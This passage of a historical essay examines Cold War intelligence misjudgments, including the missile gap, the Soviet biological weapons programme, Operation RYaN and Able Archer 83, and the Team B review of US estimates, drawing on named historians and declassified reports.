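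The Hyland panel had done what Jervis recommends, by stating in advance what it expected to see and then noticing that this had not happened. Its members also had no obvious interest in finding that the Soviets were going slowly. Even so, the panel corrected only part of the error, since it still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

### Bluffing, secrecy and the 1960 election

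The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimates. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA specialists in Soviet propaganda analysed this and similar claims, and in June two CIA analysts wrote a paper that accepted the mass production as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to make a missile programme that barely existed look huge.

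American officials had trouble persuading Congress that they had good reasons for lowering their forecasts. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the senators that the agencies had better evidence as well as a new yardstick. The senators were so sceptical that he ordered a larger search for Soviet missiles.

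Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" from at least August 1958 and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Historians disagree about how much he learned from secret briefings that year. No honest briefing could have settled whether the gap existed, though, because the August 1960 estimate gave three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. In his last State of the Union message, on 12 January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap was "always a fiction".

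Eisenhower could not publish his best evidence without revealing how the CIA had obtained it. When the CIA began circulating lower estimates for the Bison in November 1956, it did not say that the estimates came from photographs. Officials who saw only the conclusions could not judge whether the new numbers were better than the old ones.

Secrecy also misled people who were allowed to see the estimates. In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* quotes Ellsberg's recollections of working 70-hour weeks on secret studies of how to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He and a young colleague did not join the pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. Ellsberg believed in the race "on the basis of highly classified official information".

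Analysts can argue fiercely about what to do and still share a false assumption about a rival, as they did at RAND. Criticism there was frank. When Ellsberg first offered an opinion at a meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg was delighted. But the studies Ellsberg describes started from the forecast of Soviet missiles, and the new figures of 1961 invalidated nearly all of them.

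### The photographs and the four missiles

The search for missile sites that followed the Senate hearing suffered a setback on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph suspected sites, including Plesetsk. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August, the first successful Corona photographic satellite returned film that covered far more territory than the U-2 could photograph, though in less detail. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

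Other evidence pointed to a new missile. In October 1960 one exploded at Tyuratam, killing many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts inferred this from unusual flights to the test range and, later, reports from agents. They began to realize the Soviets might have skipped large-scale deployment of the SS-6 while they worked on a replacement.

The agencies were slow to lower their estimates. In June 1961 they still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, since they could not tell whether they had found so few sites because the Soviets had few or because the satellites had not yet photographed the rest. They identified two ICBM complexes in photographs taken that June and July. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), issued on 21 September, put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. By then the agencies believed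 they had good coverage of more than half the territory where launch sites were likely to be. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers.

Ellsberg writes that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Belfield attributes this figure to the June 1961 estimate, which cannot be right, because that estimate gave 50 to 100. The low end of the September range could fit Ellsberg's figure, since it allowed for only "a few launchers", at the Tyuratam test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. The high end allowed for complexes that the satellites might have missed. The agencies published a range because they were still uncertain, but later analysis supports four. Garthoff gives four as the actual figure, as do Parkinson and Potter.

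In September 1961 the agencies used the new method to forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and they had 91. The agencies also confirmed that the Soviets had a separate force of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Khrushchev had lied about his ability to hit the United States, but he could do enormous damage to its allies, as he had claimed.

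### After the gap

The columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding of the September estimate four days after it was issued, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that the government hid the true state of Soviet forces for years. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Soviets in a speech that Ellsberg had influenced that Washington knew there was no gap. According to Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the new estimate destroyed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

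Belfield, following Ellsberg, suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who four days earlier had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany. He says that the Soviets responded at once with two nuclear tests, one of them the largest explosion ever, and that the episode may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The claim about the tests is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the largest one on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible but unproven. The Soviets had few ICBMs but many medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from home. They would have had this motive without the speech, though it left them unable to bluff about their missile strength. Historians also point to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

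Correcting the estimate did not reverse the American build-up. Bird and Bird say that the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. In 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned missile force was too large, since it was based partly on an exaggerated estimate, and whether it might provoke a Soviet build-up. Weapons and Warfare says he had little effect. The government refused the largest demands, however. Gresham reports that General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

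Belfield guesses that the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. His timeline includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, two months before the first Soviet success. The gap therefore cannot explain why the United States began to develop ICBMs, but it may explain why the country bought so many so quickly.

### Was it prudent to plan for the worst?

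Garthoff explains that intelligence officers leaned towards high figures because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. Missiles also take years to build, so a government that waited for proof might have been unable to catch up. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense from 1961, argued similarly in 1967 that the United States had had to build up its forces in case the Soviets expanded theirs. The Soviets eventually did, and American estimates in the 1960s tended to be too low.

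This is a good defence of some precautions in 1957 and 1958, when the Soviets had tested an ICBM and the Americans could see very little of Soviet territory. Dispersing bombers or keeping some in the air would have protected them against a surprise attack without threatening the Soviet Union much more. It is a weaker defence of a large missile force, which the Soviets could see as a threat to their own few missiles. Garthoff thinks the estimators almost never considered that Soviet plans might partly be a response to American ones. If they were, building too many missiles as insurance could increase the danger from the Soviet Union.

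The argument also does not justify putting the safety margin into the estimate. The president was responsible for deciding how much risk to accept, but Garthoff says nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Intelligence officers sometimes answered that question themselves by raising their figures. A president who read that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles could not tell how much of that was forecast and how much was caution, and he might sensibly have added his own margin.

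## How Moscow misread Washington: biological weapons and the 1983 war scare

American analysts of the 1950s could blame Soviet secrecy for some of their errors. Soviet leaders had less excuse, because the United States debated its weapons in Congress and announced many of its decisions. Yet many Soviet officials disbelieved a truthful American announcement about biological weapons in 1969. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack that the West was not planning.

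### A treaty and a secret programme

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, according to Milton Leitenberg's written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Britain had proposed a treaty against such weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but the two superpowers had removed Britain's provision for on-site inspection from the draft, so neither could check on the other.

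At the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, run by three ministries and by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg thinks the targets must have been in Europe and China, because Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States.

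### Did fear of American cheating cause it?

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield includes the programme among his examples of mistaken races. He argues that the Soviets thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the convention, and that they cheated "at least in part" in response. According to *How U.S. Bioweapons in Ukraine Became Russia’s New Big Lie*, many Soviet officials were convinced that the Americans were lying and felt justified by this. They may have been mirror imaging, since their own government was cheating.

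The Americans had also encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971. The deception ended by mid-1971, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

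Leitenberg calls this deception "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and he notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. That omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, because the papers were written some fifteen years later. Leitenberg was less definite in the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises that book as saying the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, which gave the programme some impetus.

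The programme's history is better evidence that the belief was not the main cause. The Soviet Union started it in 1928, when, by Leitenberg's account, no other country had one. It continued after 1971 even though Soviet intelligence never located an American site, which suggests that the work did not depend on finding one. A secret Soviet arsenal also could not have deterred the Americans from using any biological weapons they had.

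Some Soviet institutions had their own reasons to want the programme. Leitenberg says its main supporters were a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the Military Industrial Commission. Soviet biology had fallen behind after Stalin backed the theories of Trofim Lysenko, which led to the suppression of genetics for decades, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Scientists who wanted to catch up would have had good reason to welcome military money. The Military Industrial Commission, whose officials promoted the programme, was also responsible for overseeing it, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

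The supposed American programme probably made it easier for people who already wanted the Soviet expansion to justify it. Better information might have weakened their case, but it is unlikely to have ended the Soviet programme. Public Soviet accusations are not evidence of how sincere the belief in an American programme was, because the Soviet government had been inventing stories of American germ warfare since 1949.

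### Operation RYaN

The generals who led the Soviet armed forces in the early 1980s remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. President Ronald Reagan was now expanding American nuclear forces, and NATO was due to start deploying new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983. From 1981, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the KGB ran a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. It was called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

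Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, did not think such an attack was imminent. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", according to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). But CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* recounts that after Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982, Moscow told KGB stations abroad that RYaN had "acquired an especial degree of urgency". In February 1983 Moscow sent some stations a permanent assignment with a list of signs to look for.

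The signs came from politics, military activity, intelligence work, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings and for officials who suddenly left receptions. Blood drives might mean that a government expected casualties, and the mass slaughter of livestock might mean that it was stockpiling food. The KGB and its allies argued for years about what belonged on the list before settling on 292 items in 1986.

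Many of these signs also appear in peacetime, which was the method's main weakness. Suppose each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a given month for innocent reasons. Moscow could then expect about 15 signs a month (292 × 0.05) when nobody was preparing for war. Analysts could interpret a monthly count only if they knew how many signs to expect in an ordinary month. If stations reported the signs they saw but not the ones they had looked for and not found, the reports would look like a steady accumulation of warnings.

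KGB officers also had reasons to report what Moscow had asked them to find. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly spied for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The London station at first ignored the requests. Once its officers realised that Moscow was serious, they sent reports in the summer of 1983 that Gordievsky later thought might have increased the alarm, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair. Moscow could easily have mistaken these reports for independent confirmation of its fears, though its own instructions had produced them.

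The KGB knew about part of this problem. In August 1984 one of its generals, Shapkin, visited East Berlin to discuss RYaN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded the talks in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984). Shapkin warned against being misled by the number of signs and wanted to list only measures that an attacker could not do without. Such a list could also have reassured Moscow, because the absence of any of these measures would be strong evidence that no attack was coming.

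By then the KGB was also withholding the full list from its officers abroad. It gave each of them one or two tasks in each of five fields and asked for monthly reports. It did this partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language", which suggests that officers who had the list might repeat its wording. A passage in Wolf's note sets a requirement for training new staff. Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, reads it as a hint that the two services worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYaN, but the passage does not say that anyone lacked it.

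### Scoring the balance of power

The KGB also tried to measure the threat by computer. *The Soviet “War Scare”*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a program called the VRYAN model, which was meant to calculate the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The program was supposed to warn the leadership if the Soviet Union became so relatively weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board as saying that the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and says its designers set American strength at 100.

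They assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it ever gained decisive superiority. They therefore used a model that compared capabilities to infer American intentions. A decline in the Soviet economy could have made the danger look greater even if nothing had changed in Washington.

Miles doubts that the Soviet leadership could have depended on RYaN's computers in 1983. The work was still at a KGB research institute, and that October the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be made. Wolf's note supports Miles. Shapkin was still explaining the plans for computer analysis in August 1984, when the division responsible for RYaN was only a month old. But the board and Miles may be describing different systems. The KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power while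 it was still designing a system to process reports from its stations.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four elements that earlier exercises lacked.

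It came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet early-warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed it as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

On 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and have it ready within 30 minutes, a total of at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every unit. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight problem, and American analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

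Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, set out these details in a 1989 memorandum that the *Editorial Note* reprints. When his commander asked whether to raise the alert level of American forces, Perroots advised against it because the evidence was insufficient. In December he learned that Soviet aircraft in Poland had also been on alert and had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

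Historians disagree on when the exercise began, and the start date affects how closely the alert matched it. Miles dates the exercise to 7 to 11 November, while Perroots remembered it starting on the 3rd. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an Air Force report to reject another common dating, 2 to 11 November.

### How Washington learned of the fear

Gordievsky told the British about the mood in Moscow, and they passed some of his reports to the Americans. Reagan saw other signs too, and a week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking them. But Robert McFarlane, then his national security adviser, later said that Gordievsky's reports had not changed the president's policy, and that Reagan had always meant to return to diplomacy after rebuilding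 American strength.

The intelligence agencies were more sceptical. In May 1984 they concluded in a special estimate that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and that the talk of war was largely propaganda against American policy. In June the intelligence officer responsible for warning listed evidence to the contrary in a memorandum, which the CIA's director forwarded to Reagan. In August the agencies repeated the May judgment almost word for word in a second estimate.

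The agencies returned to the question only after Gordievsky escaped to Britain in July 1985 and gave a fuller account of RYaN. In a 1988 estimate, they accepted that some Soviet leaders had seen a growing threat of war. Perroots was still dissatisfied, and when he retired in January 1989 he sent his memorandum to the CIA's director and the president's advisory board.

### The board and the historians

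The advisory board was independent of the agencies that had written the estimates. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations between the two countries on "a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years getting the report declassified, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

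The board also criticised the agencies' reasoning, saying they had explained away facts that did not fit. It thought they should have set out each major explanation and rated separately how likely it was to be true and how much wrongly rejecting it could harm the United States. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation, but if Soviet leaders were in fact afraid, ignoring their fear could have been disastrous. The board did not want more competitive analysis by rival teams, because it thought an estimate should not come from a "governmental debating society".

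Miles worked mainly from East German and Czechoslovak archives, along with some Soviet papers, memoirs and interviews with former officials. He found that Warsaw Pact officers knew much of the exercise's script in advance. An East German military report explained that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting about the airliner in September. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, when a disguised attack would have been most likely.

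These findings are strong evidence that the leadership did not expect an attack that week. They are weaker evidence about the Soviet air force, whose chief, Marshal Kutakhov, had ordered the alert. Miles quotes officials who say some districts took limited precautions, partly because of the national holiday on 7 November, but he does not explain why air units would have prepared nuclear weapons. Most KGB files remain closed, and former officials may not want to admit they panicked.

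The board's evidence is weakest on what the Soviet leadership thought. It interviewed no Soviet officials, though it recommended that others do so, and relied heavily on Gordievsky. He knew nothing of the air alert, never believed in the threat and suspected that RYaN might be a political ploy within the Soviet leadership. Nobody has found the urgent telegram about the exercise that he said he had seen. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the agency historian Benjamin Fischer, also concluded that the war scare was real, but Miles points out that it too depended on Gordievsky's account of the exercise.

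Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, suggested in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the balance of power in five to ten years. This fits both Andropov's remark to Mielke and the Politburo's calm in November. The Soviet air force could still have been nervous, so the exercise may have been dangerous even if nobody in the Kremlin expected war. The State Department's historians say that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, but they consider the reason unclear.

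### Doubt inside the Soviet system

Doubt was common, but nobody in these accounts had the job of arguing that the United States was not preparing an attack. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, pointed out in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet missiles, and thought the Soviet government should be equally wary of its own system. East German intelligence recalled how often earlier attempts to use computers had failed. Mielke also complained about the list of signs, but he wanted it to cover more.

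Wolf wrote in his memoirs that RYaN was a "burdensome waste of time". His 1984 note records only full agreement with the KGB's suggestions, and in it he commits his service to revising its list to match the KGB's and setting up a working group. Either he kept his doubts to himself or they grew in hindsight. Miles mentions no one who was punished for doubting RYaN. The KGB did interrogate Gordievsky in 1985, but that was because it suspected him of spying. The officers in London who thought the threat was imaginary kept their jobs and sent in their reports.

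The biological weapons programme was harder to challenge because so few people knew the facts. Leitenberg says military officials habitually lied to the Politburo about it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, certainly knew the programme existed but denied it to Western leaders. The British and Americans learned much of what they knew from Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, who defected in October 1989. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin promised to close the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. The officers advised him in January 1992 to continue it, and they stayed in their posts.

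## Outside critics of US policy: Project Solarium and Team B

Soviet officials who doubted the warnings of a Western attack had no duty to say so, but the US government twice appointed people during the Cold War to challenge official thinking about the Soviet Union. In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies. The exercise was called Project Solarium, after the White House room where he had discussed the idea. In 1976 a panel known as Team B examined the intelligence agencies' evidence on Soviet aims and concluded that the agencies had underestimated the threat.

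### Three strategies for Eisenhower

Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to contain Soviet power or try to push it back, so he asked the commandant of the National War College to run a six-week project on the question. An attachment to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953) listed the knowledge each of the project's teams would need. It recommended people for their expertise in fields such as military planning, economics and Soviet affairs, and did not mention their opinions. Most of those who served were officers or officials. The best known was George Kennan, a recently retired diplomat who had devised the policy of containment and led the team defending it.

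The planners intended all three teams to hear the same briefings from the CIA, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others, and to meet often to exchange ideas. A separate panel would criticise their drafts twice before Eisenhower heard them. The planners also wanted a cover story that the teams were reviewing national security education.

Kennan's team, Task Force A, argued for keeping strong forces, building up America's allies and exploiting Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war. According to Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953), the team wanted the United States to take "the strategic offensive", partly by negotiating for a reunified Germany and a Soviet withdrawal from Poland. The team estimated the long-run cost at about $40 billion a year or somewhat more.

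Task Force B would have drawn a line around the Soviet bloc and threatened general war if the Soviets or their clients crossed it. This meant relying less on allies and more on American nuclear weapons. Task Force C wanted to reduce Soviet power and territory by any means available, because "time has been working against us".

Task Force A had been instructed to assume the opposite, that Soviet power would decline if the West stayed strong for some years. The choice between the strategies depended heavily on whether this was true, but no team was assigned to find out. Solarium therefore tested strategies more than estimates of the Soviet Union. It also left some views out. Eisenhower's advisers rejected a fourth option, an ultimatum to Moscow to come to terms within two years, and none of the three teams had to argue that officials were exaggerating the threat.

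The teams presented their cases on 16 July 1953. Cutler, in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted that Eisenhower wanted to give each team two hours and hold all questions until the end, so that he would hear every case before anyone criticised one. According to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Eisenhower praised the presentations and had the staff of the National Security Council, his main forum for foreign and defence policy, summarise them in consultation with each team.

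The policy that the National Security Council (1953) adopted in October lists the Solarium memorandum among its references. It kept containment, as Task Force A had urged, but relied more on nuclear weapons, as Task Force B had. It also reflected Eisenhower's wish to limit military spending, although Task Force A had said its programme would exceed current budget plans. Eisenhower clearly used Solarium, but it is harder to tell whether it changed his mind, because he had worried about the cost of the arms build-up before the exercise began. It may have done more to get his divided officials to accept a decision.

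### The charge against the estimates

After the missile gap, critics faulted the CIA for overestimating Soviet missile forces, but by the mid-1970s they had the opposite complaint. In a 1974 article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the agency of having systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments. He had a good case for the 1960s. In a 1964 estimate, US intelligence agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviets wanted to match the American number of ICBMs, and they did not forecast until 1968 that the Soviets would soon overtake it.

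The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board agreed with the critics. (The same board, with different members, wrote the 1990 report on the war scare.) The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) gives the fullest account of what followed. In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a competitive analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, delayed this by suggesting that the board first examine an estimate the agencies were already writing. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, consented.

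Of the three outside panels, one studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategic objectives. The name Team B now usually refers to the third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general, and Paul Nitze. Eisenhower's planners had recommended Nitze for Kennan's team in 1953, but he did not serve on it. Some members and advisers were not outsiders, including Paul Wolfowitz, who worked for the government's arms control agency, and Jasper Welch, a serving Air Force general.

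Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), openly states that the team's members were chosen from among experts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates said, but not whether a good case could be made that those aims were less ambitious. If they found a good case for more ambitious aims, they were to explain where the estimates had gone wrong.

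The panel had access to the agencies' secret data, though the Navy kept tight control of much of its intelligence on anti-submarine warfare. It first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), and its report is dated 1 December. The members had at most twelve weeks to read the material and write a draft, which they admitted was too short.

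### Three claims about Soviet weapons

Team B thought the Soviets would have built "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviets had 235 that year. As in the bomber gap, analysts had seen a few aircraft, in this case little more than 20, and projected a large force from signs of what the factories could produce.

Team B also argued that the Backfire could attack the United States if it refuelled in the air. Team B admitted that the Soviets had few tankers, rarely practised refuelling and flew the bomber mostly on short missions, all of which suggested that they meant it for targets in Europe, China and at sea. But it pointed out that the US Air Force planned to send the FB-111, which had a shorter range, against the Soviet Union with several refuellings. Team B was using American plans to judge what the Soviets might do, although its main complaint about the estimates was that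 they suffered from mirror imaging.

The second claim concerned the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Europe and China. It shared its first two stages with the SS-16, an intercontinental missile. Team B warned that the Soviets could add the SS-16's third stage and quickly turn the whole SS-20 force on the United States. It also believed, on little evidence, that they would hide SS-16 parts to keep this option open. Team B was right that the conversion was feasible, and the intelligence agencies agreed. American negotiators took the danger seriously enough to have the SS-16 and its third stage banned in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never ratified. But the Soviets are not known to have converted any SS-20s, and they destroyed them all under a treaty signed in 1987.

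Team B's reasoning about submarines was the weakest of the three. Missile submarines were the part of the American nuclear force that the Soviets found hardest to locate. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of learning to detect and track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had been spending heavily on new ways to find submarines, including methods that did not depend on sound. It therefore found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

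The simpler explanation for why the Navy had seen no submarine-detection system was that the Soviet research had not worked. If failing to see a system were evidence that the Soviets had one, seeing a system would have to be evidence that they did not, which is absurd. Team B would presumably have treated a visible system as proof of the threat too, so nothing the Navy saw or failed to see could have reassured it. The Army's intelligence chief had reasoned better about the fruitless searches for missile sites in 1960. No evidence has emerged since 1976 that the Soviets could reliably find American missile submarines in the open ocean.

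Team B's narrower point was sound. The Americans knew little about the Soviet research, so a firm forecast that it would not succeed within ten years was overconfident, even though it turned out to be right. The panel asked for a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the answer and claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero.

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the arms control agency from 1977 to 1980, said the same of its specific allegations about weapons. Team B was right that the agencies had been underestimating Soviet military spending by about half, though the agencies had found the error themselves that year. Team B then treated the higher figure as proof that the Soviet economy placed no limit on the forces. But satellites had already counted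 many of the weapons, so the higher figure largely meant that each weapon cost more to make than the Americans had thought. Military spending was therefore a heavier burden on the Soviet economy and harder to sustain. The economy, which Team B had described as "large and expanding," stagnated in the following decade.

### The estimate, the leaks and the politics

The agencies issued their own estimate on 21 December 1976, three weeks after Team B reported. On 26 December the *New York Times* carried a claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee, whose staff studied the documents and interviewed people on both sides, called the claim incorrect. The political scientist Joshua Rovner nevertheless thinks Team B strongly influenced the estimate.

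The estimates had started to change before the panel met. Team B's report itself says that they had become more realistic about the Soviet build-up over the previous two years, and it quotes a question in the 1975 estimate about whether Soviet leaders wanted nuclear superiority. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the final wording was due to Team B and how much to continued Soviet missile deployments.

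The leaks had a clearer effect. Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had ordered secrecy, but details reached the press several times in what the Senate committee called "garbled and one-sided form". The committee could not determine who leaked them. Senator Gary Hart saw the leaks as part of a campaign to justify new weapons, while Senator Malcolm Wallop thought it unfair to hint that Team B was behind them.

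By February 1978 the panel's view that the Soviets meant to surpass the United States had gone "from heresy to respectability", as Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote with approval. The idea that American missiles would soon be vulnerable to a Soviet first strike became a theme of Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, and Pipes, Nitze and Wolfowitz all served in his administration. Some critics blame Team B for the military build-up that began late in Jimmy Carter's presidency and sped up under Reagan. Team B did supply arguments for the build-up, but the Soviets were also adding missiles and invaded Afghanistan in 1979, so it might well have happened anyway.

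### Was Team B right about Soviet intentions?

Team B's defenders care less about the bombers than about its main argument. Team B said the estimates relied on photographs and intercepted signals, which showed what the Soviets had but not why they wanted it. It said the drafters had filled that gap by assuming that Soviet leaders, like American strategists, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it. Team B thought Soviet military writings, hardened command posts and civil defence showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

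The Senate committee partly agreed with the complaint, finding the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful". Pipes said in 2003 that the evidence since the Cold War had "totally, completely" confirmed that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's. Derek Leebaert, a Cold War historian, accepts that Team B made mistakes but says Russian sources support it on the key issues. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and says American assessments of adversaries still have some of the faults it identified.

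Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, separates how the Soviet military planned to fight if war came from what Soviet leaders wanted to achieve. Almost everyone accepted that Soviet military doctrine was offensive. As for the leaders' aims, there was much more evidence that they would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. In Betts's view, Pipes confused plans with aims by comparing Soviet war plans with American political aims and with American officials' public statements about deterrence, when he should have compared them with American war plans.

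The evidence for aggressive aims was also ambiguous, since a government that feared a nuclear attack would build shelters too. Team B conceded that the Soviets had been cautious and had usually backed down in confrontations with the United States, but it attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would grow bolder as they grew stronger. That could have been true, but it meant that Soviet restraint could not count against the theory, at least until the Soviets were strong. Team B criticised the estimates for their hidden assumptions but did not say what Soviet behaviour would have changed its own mind, which Jervis recommends doing.

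### Choosing the critics

The Senate committee did not try to decide whether Team B or the agencies were right. It approved of outside review in principle and praised the two technical panels, where both sides had learned from each other. It objected that the choice of members for the third panel had made the outcome "predetermined", and that this panel had spent much of its time on old estimates when it had agreed to write alternatives to parts of the new one. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous and articulate opponents.

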